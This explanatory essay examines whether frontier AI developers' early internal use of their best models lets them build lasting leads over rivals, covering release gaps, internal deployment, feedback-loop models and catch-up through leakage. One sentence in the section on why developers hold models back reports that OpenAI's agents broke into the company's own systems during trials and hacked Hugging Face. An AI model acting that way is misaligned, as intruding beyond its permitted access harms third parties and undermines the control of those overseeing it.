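# Early access to the most capable AI models, and the concern that leading developers pull up the ladder

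## What early access is and why it matters now

Early access to an AI model is the period in which the company that trained it, or partners that company picks, can use the model and rivals cannot. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. They get such a period with each new model, if only because testing a model and preparing it for customers takes time. This period matters more than it would for most products because frontier models now write much of the code and do some of the research that goes into their successors. A developer can therefore use its newest model to help build the next one while competitors use whatever is on sale.

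Some people in the field expect this head start to compound into a lead that no rival can close. They also suspect that the leading companies will reinforce this lead by denying others the tools they used themselves, which critics call pulling up the ladder. Others answer that leads in AI have so far been short, and that a company can have good reasons to keep a dangerous model to itself for a while. The dispute intensified in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model it did not intend to sell to the general public.

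### From training run to release

Training a frontier model starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict text from a very large body of data, usually over weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Post-training then turns the result into a usable assistant or agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced that April, describes the usual order. The company pretrained the model on web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, then post-trained it towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. It saved copies, or snapshots, during training and kept a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Staff and outside groups, including government bodies, tested the model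 for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control. A general release would normally follow.

A developer's staff can start using a working snapshot without waiting for that last step, whereas customers have to wait until the tests are finished, the safeguards work and there are enough chips to serve them. Before Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to widespread internal use on 24 February 2026, it ran a 24-hour internal review, for the first time, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The system card appeared six weeks later. OpenAI has used a model even earlier. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company set a model to work on mathematics while still training it, and moved its agents to a further-trained version partway through the project.

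Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too narrow. It counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems that train models, even if the public can use the same model. That definition suits an auditor who worries about sabotage. For competition, exclusive use matters more, since a model that anyone can rent gives its maker no head start. However, a company can keep an advantage after release by running its model without the limits it places on customers.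 Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with limits on using it to build rival models.

The release gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. It roughly equals the delay before release multiplied by the pace of progress. If models improve twice as fast as before, a five-week delay leaves as large a gap as a ten-week delay used to. People often quote the gap in months, which can therefore mislead.

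### The gap in dated cases

Long delays before release predate the current argument. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues. *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that OpenAI kept o1, its first "reasoning" model, secret for ten months. The essay argues that companies had since come to release models soon after finishing training and tests, largely because of competition. Cases since mid-2025 only partly support this.

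In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by solving five of six problems and scoring 35 out of 42 points. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said in a thread, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, that the company would release GPT-5 soon but nothing with this level of mathematical ability "for several months". When GPT-5 came out in early August, OpenAI therefore already had a stronger model, at least in mathematics, than the new flagship it was offering customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model* reports a mundane reason for such delays from Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, who said that public releases now have to meet high standards of polish.

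Claude Mythos Preview was a different case because Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to partners that maintain important software and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of the same class available to the public, on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), fifteen weeks after its own staff began using Mythos Preview.

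Governments can widen the gap too. Later in June, a directive from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted users. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, because it had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI's mathematics results this autumn show most clearly how quickly the gap between internal and public models reopens. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that by 1 August an internal version of OpenAI's next flagship, Astra, had solved ten problems on which mathematicians had made no headway for at least a decade. The public got GPT-6 Astra about five weeks later, on 3 September. By then OpenAI already had an internal model, in training since 28 August, that it called "significantly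 more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". On 1 September it put agents running on the newer model to work on the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. About 88 hours later, a group of some 10,000 agents had settled one of them by proving that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI's next public frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. The gap lasted eleven weeks if that model descends from the one behind the proof, and longer if it does not.

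Other proofs that autumn also came from unreleased models. One at OpenAI helped produce proofs for hundreds of problems, and a mathematician at Anthropic used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, describes both cases and draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Axios that the unreleased models were "far more powerful" than the public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to stop training new models. Others were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use and give outsiders access only through particular products, such as those for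 science or enterprise work.

The sources for that report are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but the description fits what OpenAI had said publicly in September. The report came one week after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, when the gap between its internal and public models should have been near its smallest. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the gap in its reply. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

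Nobody outside the developers has regular data on such gaps. Every case above is public because a company chose to announce it or because staff talked to a reporter, so spectacular results are more likely to come out than ordinary ones. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires quarterly summaries of how developers assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to describe how they use a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies which facts about internal deployment a developer has to disclose.

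### Why developers hold models back

Some of the delay is for testing. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) note that companies keep each major model in-house for months of safety tests and refinement, and they approve of this. They would also use this time as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders get the new model before attackers do. Testing mattered more in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems during trials and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) links that summer's delay of Astra to such worries.

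Fear of misuse explains the more selective releases. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview's cyber abilities as the main reason for withholding it. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI at first limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In *Cut Off*, an essay from spring 2026, Leicht expects staged access to become routine, with the government and chosen defenders first, vetted firms next, and everyone else some months later, perhaps only through limited products. Leicht also names preventing distillation as a motive, for both security and business reasons. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of its ability. By Leicht's account, it has helped fast followers such as China's DeepSeek stay within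 six to nine months of the frontier. A developer whose work others can copy that quickly has little time to earn back what it spent, so it has reason to be selective about customers.

Computing power is also scarce. An ordinary software company can serve one more customer for almost nothing, but every answer from a frontier model occupies expensive chips. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until 22 June 2026, after which subscribers had to buy usage credits, and that it planned to put the model back once it had enough capacity. Internal projects use the same kind of resource, so a company short of chips has to choose between them and its customers. Across all the problems in its September effort, OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens (the word fragments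 in which developers meter use), and Willison calculated that this output would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

Developers also have a strategic reason to withhold their best models. Delaney and Acharya ask, "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?" Stix and colleagues argue that a developer that can automate its own researchers might go from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions, and the income from selling access could then look small beside the gain from keeping the model private. But training runs are expensive and customers pay for them, and a company that stops selling leaves those customers to its rivals. The prediction that developers would keep their models private has come true only in part so far, since OpenAI released two frontier models between September and November 2026.

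Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart, because the same delay can serve all of them. Anthropic says in a footnote to its system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. The decision can be read as extra caution, but it rested on the company's judgement alone.

There is also a safety case against holding models back. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that the dangerous step is letting a model do AI research inside the company, because that model shapes the goals of its successors. Delaying only the public release doesn't prevent this, and it gives society less time to see what is coming. The essay recommends against such delays unless the developer also slows development and internal use. It says "plausibly the biggest downside" of release is that rivals can use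 a public model for their own AI research or distil it, which speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's lead. People who want more competition would see the smaller lead as a benefit.

### Where the ladder comes from

The phrase goes back to Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century German economist, who wrote that whoever has reached the summit "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up". He was describing England, which had built its industry behind protective tariffs and then recommended free trade to countries that had yet to build theirs. The South Korean economist Ha-Joon Chang made the phrase popular again with *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). In May 2023, just after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified at a Senate hearing on AI rules, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge applied the phrase to AI in *OpenAI Rushed Up the Ladder It Is Now Kicking Away*. The article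 predicted that a leader would try the same tactic next in AI because the industry was so young and unequal.

The 2026 version of the charge is about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones, and names David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, as one of the critics.

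In both of these disputes, the ladder is a matter of law, which determines who may build or publish a model and under what conditions. With early access, the ladder is the model itself, which a developer can use for its own research and withhold from others. The comparison with List's England fits only loosely. England could only advise other countries against tariffs, whereas a developer can cut off a customer's access. On the other hand, a rival that loses access can still train its own model or download an open one. List's image also implies a motive, but a company that restricts a model out of sincere fear of misuse puts its rivals at the same disadvantage as one that does so cynically.

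### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about early access often treat three questions as one: whether the head start lasts, whether the leader can use it against rivals, and whether it matters beyond the market.

Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the company furthest ahead is best placed to extend its lead. The fast followers Leicht describes are evidence against this, but outsiders can't distil a model that is kept inside the company, because distillation requires access to the model's outputs.

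Even a short lead can hurt competitors. A developer a few months ahead can refuse to serve them, or can sell them a weaker version of its model, and if this delays them enough, its lead may grow. A developer with a long lead, however, could sell its best model to everyone without harming its rivals.

Even if several developers compete closely, each could keep its strongest model internal, where governments and the public can't see it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of release, because the choices a company makes with its private models determine which public models exist later, and when. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could gather enough power this way, without anyone noticing, to disrupt democratic institutions. Leicht worries more that countries without frontier access may end up poorer and less safe than those that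 have it, no matter how many American companies compete to supply them.

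## The view that early access grows into a lasting lead

People who expect a head start to last usually describe a feedback loop. A developer trains a model that is good at AI research and starts using it before anyone else can. Its researchers then work faster than their rivals, so its next model arrives sooner or is better. The developer is also the first to use that model, and its advantage grows with each round. If this goes on for long enough, rivals fall so far behind that they can't catch up through hard work or copying.

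The claim is that early access can give a company a lead that persists or grows even when its rivals spend about as much as it does. This differs from a lead that a company keeps by buying many more chips than anyone else. For this to happen, AI has to speed up AI research substantially, the leader's private model has to speed it up more than the models its rivals use, and the leader has to gain ground faster than rivals can recover it by learning from its work. Writers on this feedback loop tend to say least about the last condition.

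### The argument in its holders' terms

The most detailed version of this view comes from the research organisation Forethought. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) start from I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would design better ones still. They distinguish three such loops. In one, AI improves AI software, such as training algorithms and data. In another it designs better chips, and in the third it builds more of them.

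The software loop matters most for rivalry between AI companies because a developer can run it alone on chips it already has. The authors expect whoever owns the most chips and starts with the best algorithms to progress fastest. They think power could end up with one country or even one company if the resulting "software intelligence explosion" were large enough for the frontrunner to "pull very far ahead". The loops through chip design and manufacturing would spread the gains more widely because they depend on firms in places like Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The case for a lasting lead is therefore strongest if software improvements can sustain rapid progress on their own.

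Whether they can depends mostly on how much extra output a developer gets from extra research effort. If doubling the effort more than doubles software efficiency, progress speeds up, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so the next doubling takes less time. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of cognitive effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the simplest case, where the AI workforce grows in step with software efficiency and nothing else holds it back, a value of 1.2 means each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before. At 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50 per cent chance that software progress would accelerate by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

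When AI progress speeds up, a lead of the same length also becomes a larger gap in ability. Davidson and colleagues say that "effective" training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had recently been doubling about every three months, and that a thousandfold increase had produced a jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that pace, a company three months ahead is one doubling ahead. If progress went ten times as fast, the same company would be ten doublings ahead, or roughly a thousandfold. Two companies could then follow the same path three months apart and still differ by a generation of models. I think this is the best argument for the view, because it doesn't require the lead to grow in calendar time.

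*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story as a month-by-month scenario. Its fictional leader, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. It uses a model called Agent-1 internally and makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster than it would without AI, "and more importantly, faster than their competitors". Agent-1 helps to train Agent-2, which triples the pace. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, officially because it is dangerous, but also because the company wants to concentrate on its own research. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help to produce Agent-3, which quadruples the pace, and OpenBrain keeps that model in-house too.

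The scenario describes one possible future, and its authors say that their forecast is much less grounded after 2026. They named 2027 as the most likely year for AI as capable as people, but their median dates were already somewhat later. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median date for an AI that can outperform the best human programmers. The mechanism could still be right even if the dates are wrong.

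Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) makes part of this argument about Anthropic itself. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark answer the objection that AI can't drive progress until it has good judgement about which problems to work on. They write that breakthrough ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Favaro and Clark say Claude is already good at that. They argue that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, their evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because each researcher can direct far more work than before. They think the most likely future is one in which people set the direction and AI does most of the rest.

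The essay is about how fast the field moves, and Favaro and Clark don't claim that any company's lead would become permanent. They write that a developer that paused on its own would only "change who the front-runner is", and that whoever carried on while others paused "could inherit the lead". These remarks suggest that the leader's rivals are close behind. The essay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects AI to speed up research, but weak evidence that it expects the gap between companies to widen.

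Delaney and Acharya expect the incentive to withhold models to grow as AI approaches human skill at technical work, so that some important systems may never reach the public. A fast follower, a developer that stays close behind by copying or using the leader's work, could then reach the frontier only by stealing an internal model soon after training. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper likewise describe the advantages of automating scarce expertise as "too valuable to forego". They note that OpenAI's Sam Altman had set a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a newsletter issue from June 2026, describes the companies as racing to fully automate research to outcompete each other, even though they recognise that they could lose control of the result.

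### A simple model of the lead

An equation makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree. The one below is purely an illustration, with round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and none of the authors above uses it. Let G be the leader's lead, measured in months of progress at the pace researchers would manage without AI. Then

dG/dt = D − mG

The left side is the change in the lead each month. D is the leader's research speed-up minus the rival's, where a speed-up is how many times faster research goes with a given model's help than without it. In the last term, m is the share of the lead that rivals close each month by copying, hiring the leader's staff or reading what it publishes.

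Suppose the leader works at 1.9 times the unaided pace and its rivals at 1.5 times, so that D is 0.4. If the rivals close a tenth of the gap each month (m = 0.1), the lead settles at 4 months, because they then close the gap as fast as the leader widens it. If they close only a fiftieth (m = 0.02), the lead settles at 20 months. Starting from zero, the lead takes about seven months to reach half its eventual size in the first case and nearly three years in the second.

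These leads are measured in months of unaided progress, but the rival is working faster than that. At 1.5 times the unaided pace, its own research could bring it to the leader's current position in under three calendar months if the lead is 4 months, and in about thirteen if the lead is 20.

If D stays constant, an advantage from early access lengthens the lead, but the lead eventually levels off. The compounding argument requires D to grow with the lead, on the grounds that a company further ahead has a better model relative to whatever its rivals can use. The simplest way to write this is D = kG, where k is the extra speed-up from each month of lead. The lead then grows without limit whenever k is larger than m. With k = 0.15 and m = 0.1, it grows by about 5 per cent a month, so a three-month lead becomes about six months after 14 months and twelve after 28. With k = 0.05, it would instead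 halve about every 14 months.

Feedback can lengthen a lead even when it is too weak to make the lead grow without limit. If a leader gains 0.4 months of lead each month from a fixed advantage, plus 0.05 months for each month it is already ahead, and rivals close a tenth of the gap each month, the lead settles at 8 months, compared with 4 months without the feedback.

Early access affects both D and m. If the leader sold its best model to everyone on the day its own staff began using it, D would fall to nearly zero and the lead would shrink. Withholding the model keeps D up and probably also lowers m, because rivals can't distill the model. Halving m lengthens the settled lead as much as doubling D does.

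Economists have built fuller models of the same kind. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, models two competing economies instead of two companies. In the model, a temporary head start widens the gap in AI quality, as does what the leader learns by using AI widely. The gap also feeds back on itself. If that feedback is negative, the gap closes over time, halving about every five years at a rate of −0.14 a year. If it is positive, better AI helps the leader build better AI, and the gap widens by itself.

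Sytsma also finds that a lead can become permanent without that kind of self-improvement. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use teaches the leader how to improve its AI. Suppose that the gap in quality and the gap in use would each shrink at a rate of 0.14 a year on their own. In Sytsma's equations, both would still widen if each pushed the other up at a rate of 0.15 a year, provided the leader had enough hardware and investment kept pace. This result weakens the argument that secrecy helps the leader, because a developer that keeps its best model private gives up some of what it would learn from widespread use, along with revenue that would pay for more chips.

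Sytsma finds, across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, that some leads fade and others compound into dominance. A follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that the strength of each effect never changes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, a runaway lead would generally become very large but finite. The same is true of the simple equation above, so "without limit" shouldn't be taken literally.

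### What holds the loop back

The most obvious limit is computing power. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a company that can generate a thousand times as many ideas still can't test them all without more chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, and they argue that this delay makes a jump to superintelligence within hours or days very unlikely. However, developers can improve an existing model much faster through post-training.

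A general rule about bottlenecks, known in computing as Amdahl's law, explains why a large gain in one task can bring a modest gain overall. If AI makes 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the 80 per cent took no time, the job would go only five times as fast. Anthropic reports that it has already hit such a bottleneck, because Claude produces code faster than people can review it. In *AI 2027*, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each running at 30 times human speed, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. *AI 2027* also attributes only about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more computing power. Its early figure of 50 per cent faster algorithmic progress therefore means about 25 per cent faster progress overall.

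Amdahl's law also implies, though these authors don't say so, that having the better model can matter less as models improve. Suppose the leader's model always does the automated 80 per cent of research twice as fast as the rival's. When the two models do that part ten and five times as fast as people, the leader's overall speed-up is 3.6 and the rival's is 2.8, a difference of 0.8. When better models do it fifty and twenty-five times as fast, the overall speed-ups are 4.6 and 4.3, a difference of only 0.3, because both companies are now mostly waiting for the same slow steps.

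The conclusion reverses if the leader's new model can do some of those slow steps. If it did 90 per cent of the work at fifty times human speed while the rival's model still did 80 per cent, the leader would go about 8.5 times as fast as it would without AI, against 4.3 for the rival. The size of the lead therefore depends largely on whether new models do the same parts of research faster or take on parts that only people could do before. The ability most often named as missing is research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments to run. Favaro and Clark think this may be another skill that AI fails at for a time and then learns.

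Believers in the loop also have an answer on computing power. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, argues that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. He says that about half of AI scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms, which shows that a company can progress without buying proportionally more chips. But researchers found those algorithms while their computing power for experiments was also growing, so we can't tell from the figure how quickly they would have found them with a fixed supply. If chips turn out to be the main constraint, the company with the most chips will lead, and early access to a good model will matter less.

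Ideas also get harder to find. *AI 2027* illustrates this with the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, which it supposes has been halving every year. If AI suddenly made research a hundred times as fast, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before it levelled off. Davidson and colleagues guess that software could improve about a trillionfold before it reached physical limits, a gain they equate to about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They also find fairly plausible a scenario in which software progress surges, then slows down after only a thousandfold gain.

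Diminishing returns slow the leader first, because the leader has to find each new idea while followers can learn from its successes. Once the leader reaches a plateau, followers keep catching up. A lead that lasted until then could still have large effects, but it would eventually end unless the leader used the time to secure some other advantage.

### What AI researchers expect companies to do

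The loop favours the leader only if the leader keeps its best research models private, at least for a while. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 AI researchers whether companies would do so. They had invited 182 people, and interviewed those who agreed for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so in the past. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at non-profits. The interviewers found 15 of them through published papers or conference workshops, and the other ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

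The interviewers asked participants to suppose that AI systems could significantly accelerate AI research, and then asked whether organisations would release these systems or keep them internal. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a more qualified answer, for example that it would vary by company. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, saying that 17 of the 25 participants expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. This looser claim may explain part of the difference, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two counts. The lower count is safer to use because the paper breaks it down.

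Those who expected secrecy most often mentioned competition. In 12 interviews, participants said that releasing a model that speeds up research would also speed up the company's competitors. In ten, they mentioned scarce computing power. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, so the computing would be worth more used inside the company than sold. In six interviews, participants raised security or the risk that others would copy the model's abilities.

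The most common reason participants gave for expecting release was money, which came up in ten interviews. A startup founder said that people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. In seven interviews participants expected governments to step in, and one imagined the FBI raiding a company that kept such a system to itself. Six pointed to differences in business model and culture, such as Meta's tradition of openness. Four argued that companies would earn more by selling to specialists in fields the companies know little about. Three doubted that companies could keep secrets, since staff change jobs and other researchers make the same discoveries.

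Some participants described a middle course, in which a company trains a large model, never releases it, and uses it to train cheaper models for sale. This fits later events better than either simple answer. Developers have kept releasing powerful models, and some have restricted the parts that would help rivals most, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic cited concern about accelerated development, though according to the Center for AI Safety, critics suspected that it did not want its models to help its competitors.

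The study has weaknesses as a forecast. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and people who agree to be interviewed about an intelligence explosion probably take the idea more seriously than most. Field alone developed the categories of reasons, and Claude sorted the answers into internal, qualified and public. The interviews took place before most of the releases and delays of 2026. They are more useful as a record of the reasons insiders find convincing. The main reason for secrecy was the one the compounding argument predicts.

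The participants were less sure that the loop would lead to explosive growth. In sixteen of the interviews they doubted it on technical grounds, and in eleven they named computing power as a limit. People at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants raised the concentration of power as a worry in only six interviews. In one of these, a former researcher at a frontier company feared a "winner-take-all" race in which the first to automate research would gain permanent control of AI development.

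### A model in reserve as a deterrent

An unreleased model could protect a lead even if it did nothing to speed up research. Suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to spend $10 billion on a model to compete with the two best companies. The newcomer will earn the money back only if its model is among the best when it goes on sale. If one of the incumbents already has a stronger model that it hasn't released, it can release that model, or cut its prices, as soon as the newcomer launches. Customers would then have little reason to buy the third-best model. Investors who foresee this won't put up the money, so the incumbent never has to release the model or cut its prices.

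Two or three developers could stay at the top of the market this way for years, with high profits and few new challengers. Economists have long studied a similar tactic in manufacturing, where an established firm builds more factory capacity than it needs so that it could flood the market if anyone entered. People who apply the idea to AI compare AI with computer processors, where Intel and AMD were dangerous to challenge because they could release improvements they had been holding back.

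*AI 2027* describes something similar. When rival public models catch up with OpenBrain's, the company releases Agent-1, which it has been using internally. Later, just as others seem to be closing in again, it releases a version that is ten times cheaper. *AI 2027* presents these moves as ordinary competition, but a potential entrant would draw the same lesson from them.

The deterrent doesn't need a growing lead. In the equation above, a lead that had settled at four months could be enough, provided the incumbent kept most of it unreleased. Potential entrants do have to believe that the reserve exists, and developers have encouraged that belief by announcing results from models they had not yet released. They had other reasons for doing so, such as impressing customers and recruits, so the announcements don't show an intention to deter anyone.

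Practical limits weaken this threat. An incumbent can hurt an entrant with a reserve model only if it has enough chips to serve the entrant's customers, and Anthropic was short of capacity when it launched Fable 5. Government review can also delay a release. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asked companies to give the US government new models 30 days before general release. This would give an entrant some warning and time to sell, unless the incumbent had already submitted its reserve model.

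Some entrants also have reasons to build models even if theirs won't be among the best. A government may not want to rely on a foreign company's model, and large customers may support a weaker supplier to avoid depending on one or two strong ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was on course to raise $7.4 billion in its first funding round in June 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months earlier, so at least some investors were willing to back a challenger knowing that a competitor was holding back a stronger model.

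## The view that leads leak away, and how fast rivals have caught up

Other people in the field expect a head start to fade unless the leader keeps renewing it, because discovering something takes far more work than learning it from somebody else. The leader has to run the experiments that fail as well as those that succeed, while rivals see what worked, and often how, some months later. The further ahead the leader gets, the more there is for rivals to learn from it. The term mG in the equation above represents this catching up, as the part of the lead that rivals recover each month.

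People who hold this view can point to history. In early 2023 no competitor had a public model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4. By November 2026 Google and Anthropic were taking turns at the top of a widely used ranking, and a Chinese company had released a model that was free to download and two or three months behind the best on sale.

### How a lead leaks

The simplest channel is publication. Developers say less about their methods than they once did, but even a bare announcement helps rivals by showing them which line of research works. OpenAI did not publish the recipe for o1, and it hid the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. DeepSeek still built R1, an open-weight rival to o1. R1 came out 130 days after a closed model first reached its score, according to the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. DeepSeek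 also published a paper on how it trained R1, so other developers could use the method.

Staff who change employers take their knowledge with them. A researcher who moves to a rival can't lawfully take files but will remember which experiments failed, and knowing what not to try can save months of computing. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Some of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that companies could keep their advances secret, partly because staff change jobs. It is hard to measure how much this helps rivals catch up, since neither employer has a reason to disclose what a recruit knew.

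Rivals also buy from the same suppliers. Much post-training now takes place in reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model practises a task and gets a score. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, says that a few leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments and datasets, and that fast followers, often in China, buy them later "at a steep discount". A leader could prevent this by building its environments in-house or paying for exclusive rights, but either would cost more.

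Each open-weight release gives every developer the same new starting point. A company can download the model, study it, train it further and have it write code or training data, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. A rival that loses access to the leader's model can therefore still use the best open one. Running such a model takes a lot of equipment, though. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in the summer of 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. A company that hopes to compete at the frontier can afford that, though hobbyists can't.

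Rivals find some advances independently, without any leak. Competing developers read the same papers, use similar chips and hire from the same universities, so they often work towards the same idea at the same time. Secrecy then protects an idea only until a rival finds it too, which could happen sooner if AI systems speed up the search for ideas at several companies at once.

Finally, frontier models cost so much that developers have to sell access to them, and rivals can use, test and copy a model that is on sale. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it was planning a stock market listing that it hoped would raise about $100 billion, and it priced the model 20 per cent below its predecessor, according to Heute's *Claudes neues KI-Modell Fable 5.2 stürmt an die Spitze*. Prices are falling across the market. On OpenRouter, a service through which programmers rent models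 from many companies, the average price of a paid token fell by 83 per cent between early January and mid-November 2026, UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026) reports. Part of the fall may come from customers switching to cheaper models, but this switching also puts pressure on companies that sell expensive ones.

Selling gives the leader more than revenue. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a company that only publishes weights doesn't get. This would be an example of the learning from wide use in Sytsma's model.

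### Whitfill's fast follower

Parker Whitfill argues against the feedback loop on the grounds that developers need to sell access to their models. Suppose that OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. It would take the lead after spending far less on research, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill guesses that believers in the loop expect OpenAI to ban GPT-8 from helping competitors, and asks whether anyone has explained how it could do so, legally or technically.

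If each generation takes $20 billion of research, for example, OpenAI will have spent $60 billion by the time it sells GPT-8, while the follower might have spent $10 billion on keeping a capable team and enough chips ready. Both companies can then use GPT-8 to work on the next model.

The follower doesn't automatically take the lead, though, because OpenAI also has GPT-8 and had it first. If the two companies had equal skill and computing power, OpenAI would finish GPT-9 earlier by roughly the time it had used GPT-8 internally before release. So I think the argument supports a weaker conclusion than Whitfill draws. OpenAI's earlier spending gives it only a short head start once the results are on sale, which makes it less attractive to be the company that pays for each new generation.

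The usual reply is that OpenAI would not sell GPT-8. It could keep its best model for internal use and release something weaker, or sell models that are very capable but only at narrow tasks. It could also sell what the AI makes, such as finished software, without giving customers access to the AI itself. Or it could limit how much each customer can use, since a rival would need a great deal of computing to run thousands of AI researchers. Anthropic has already done some of this with Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

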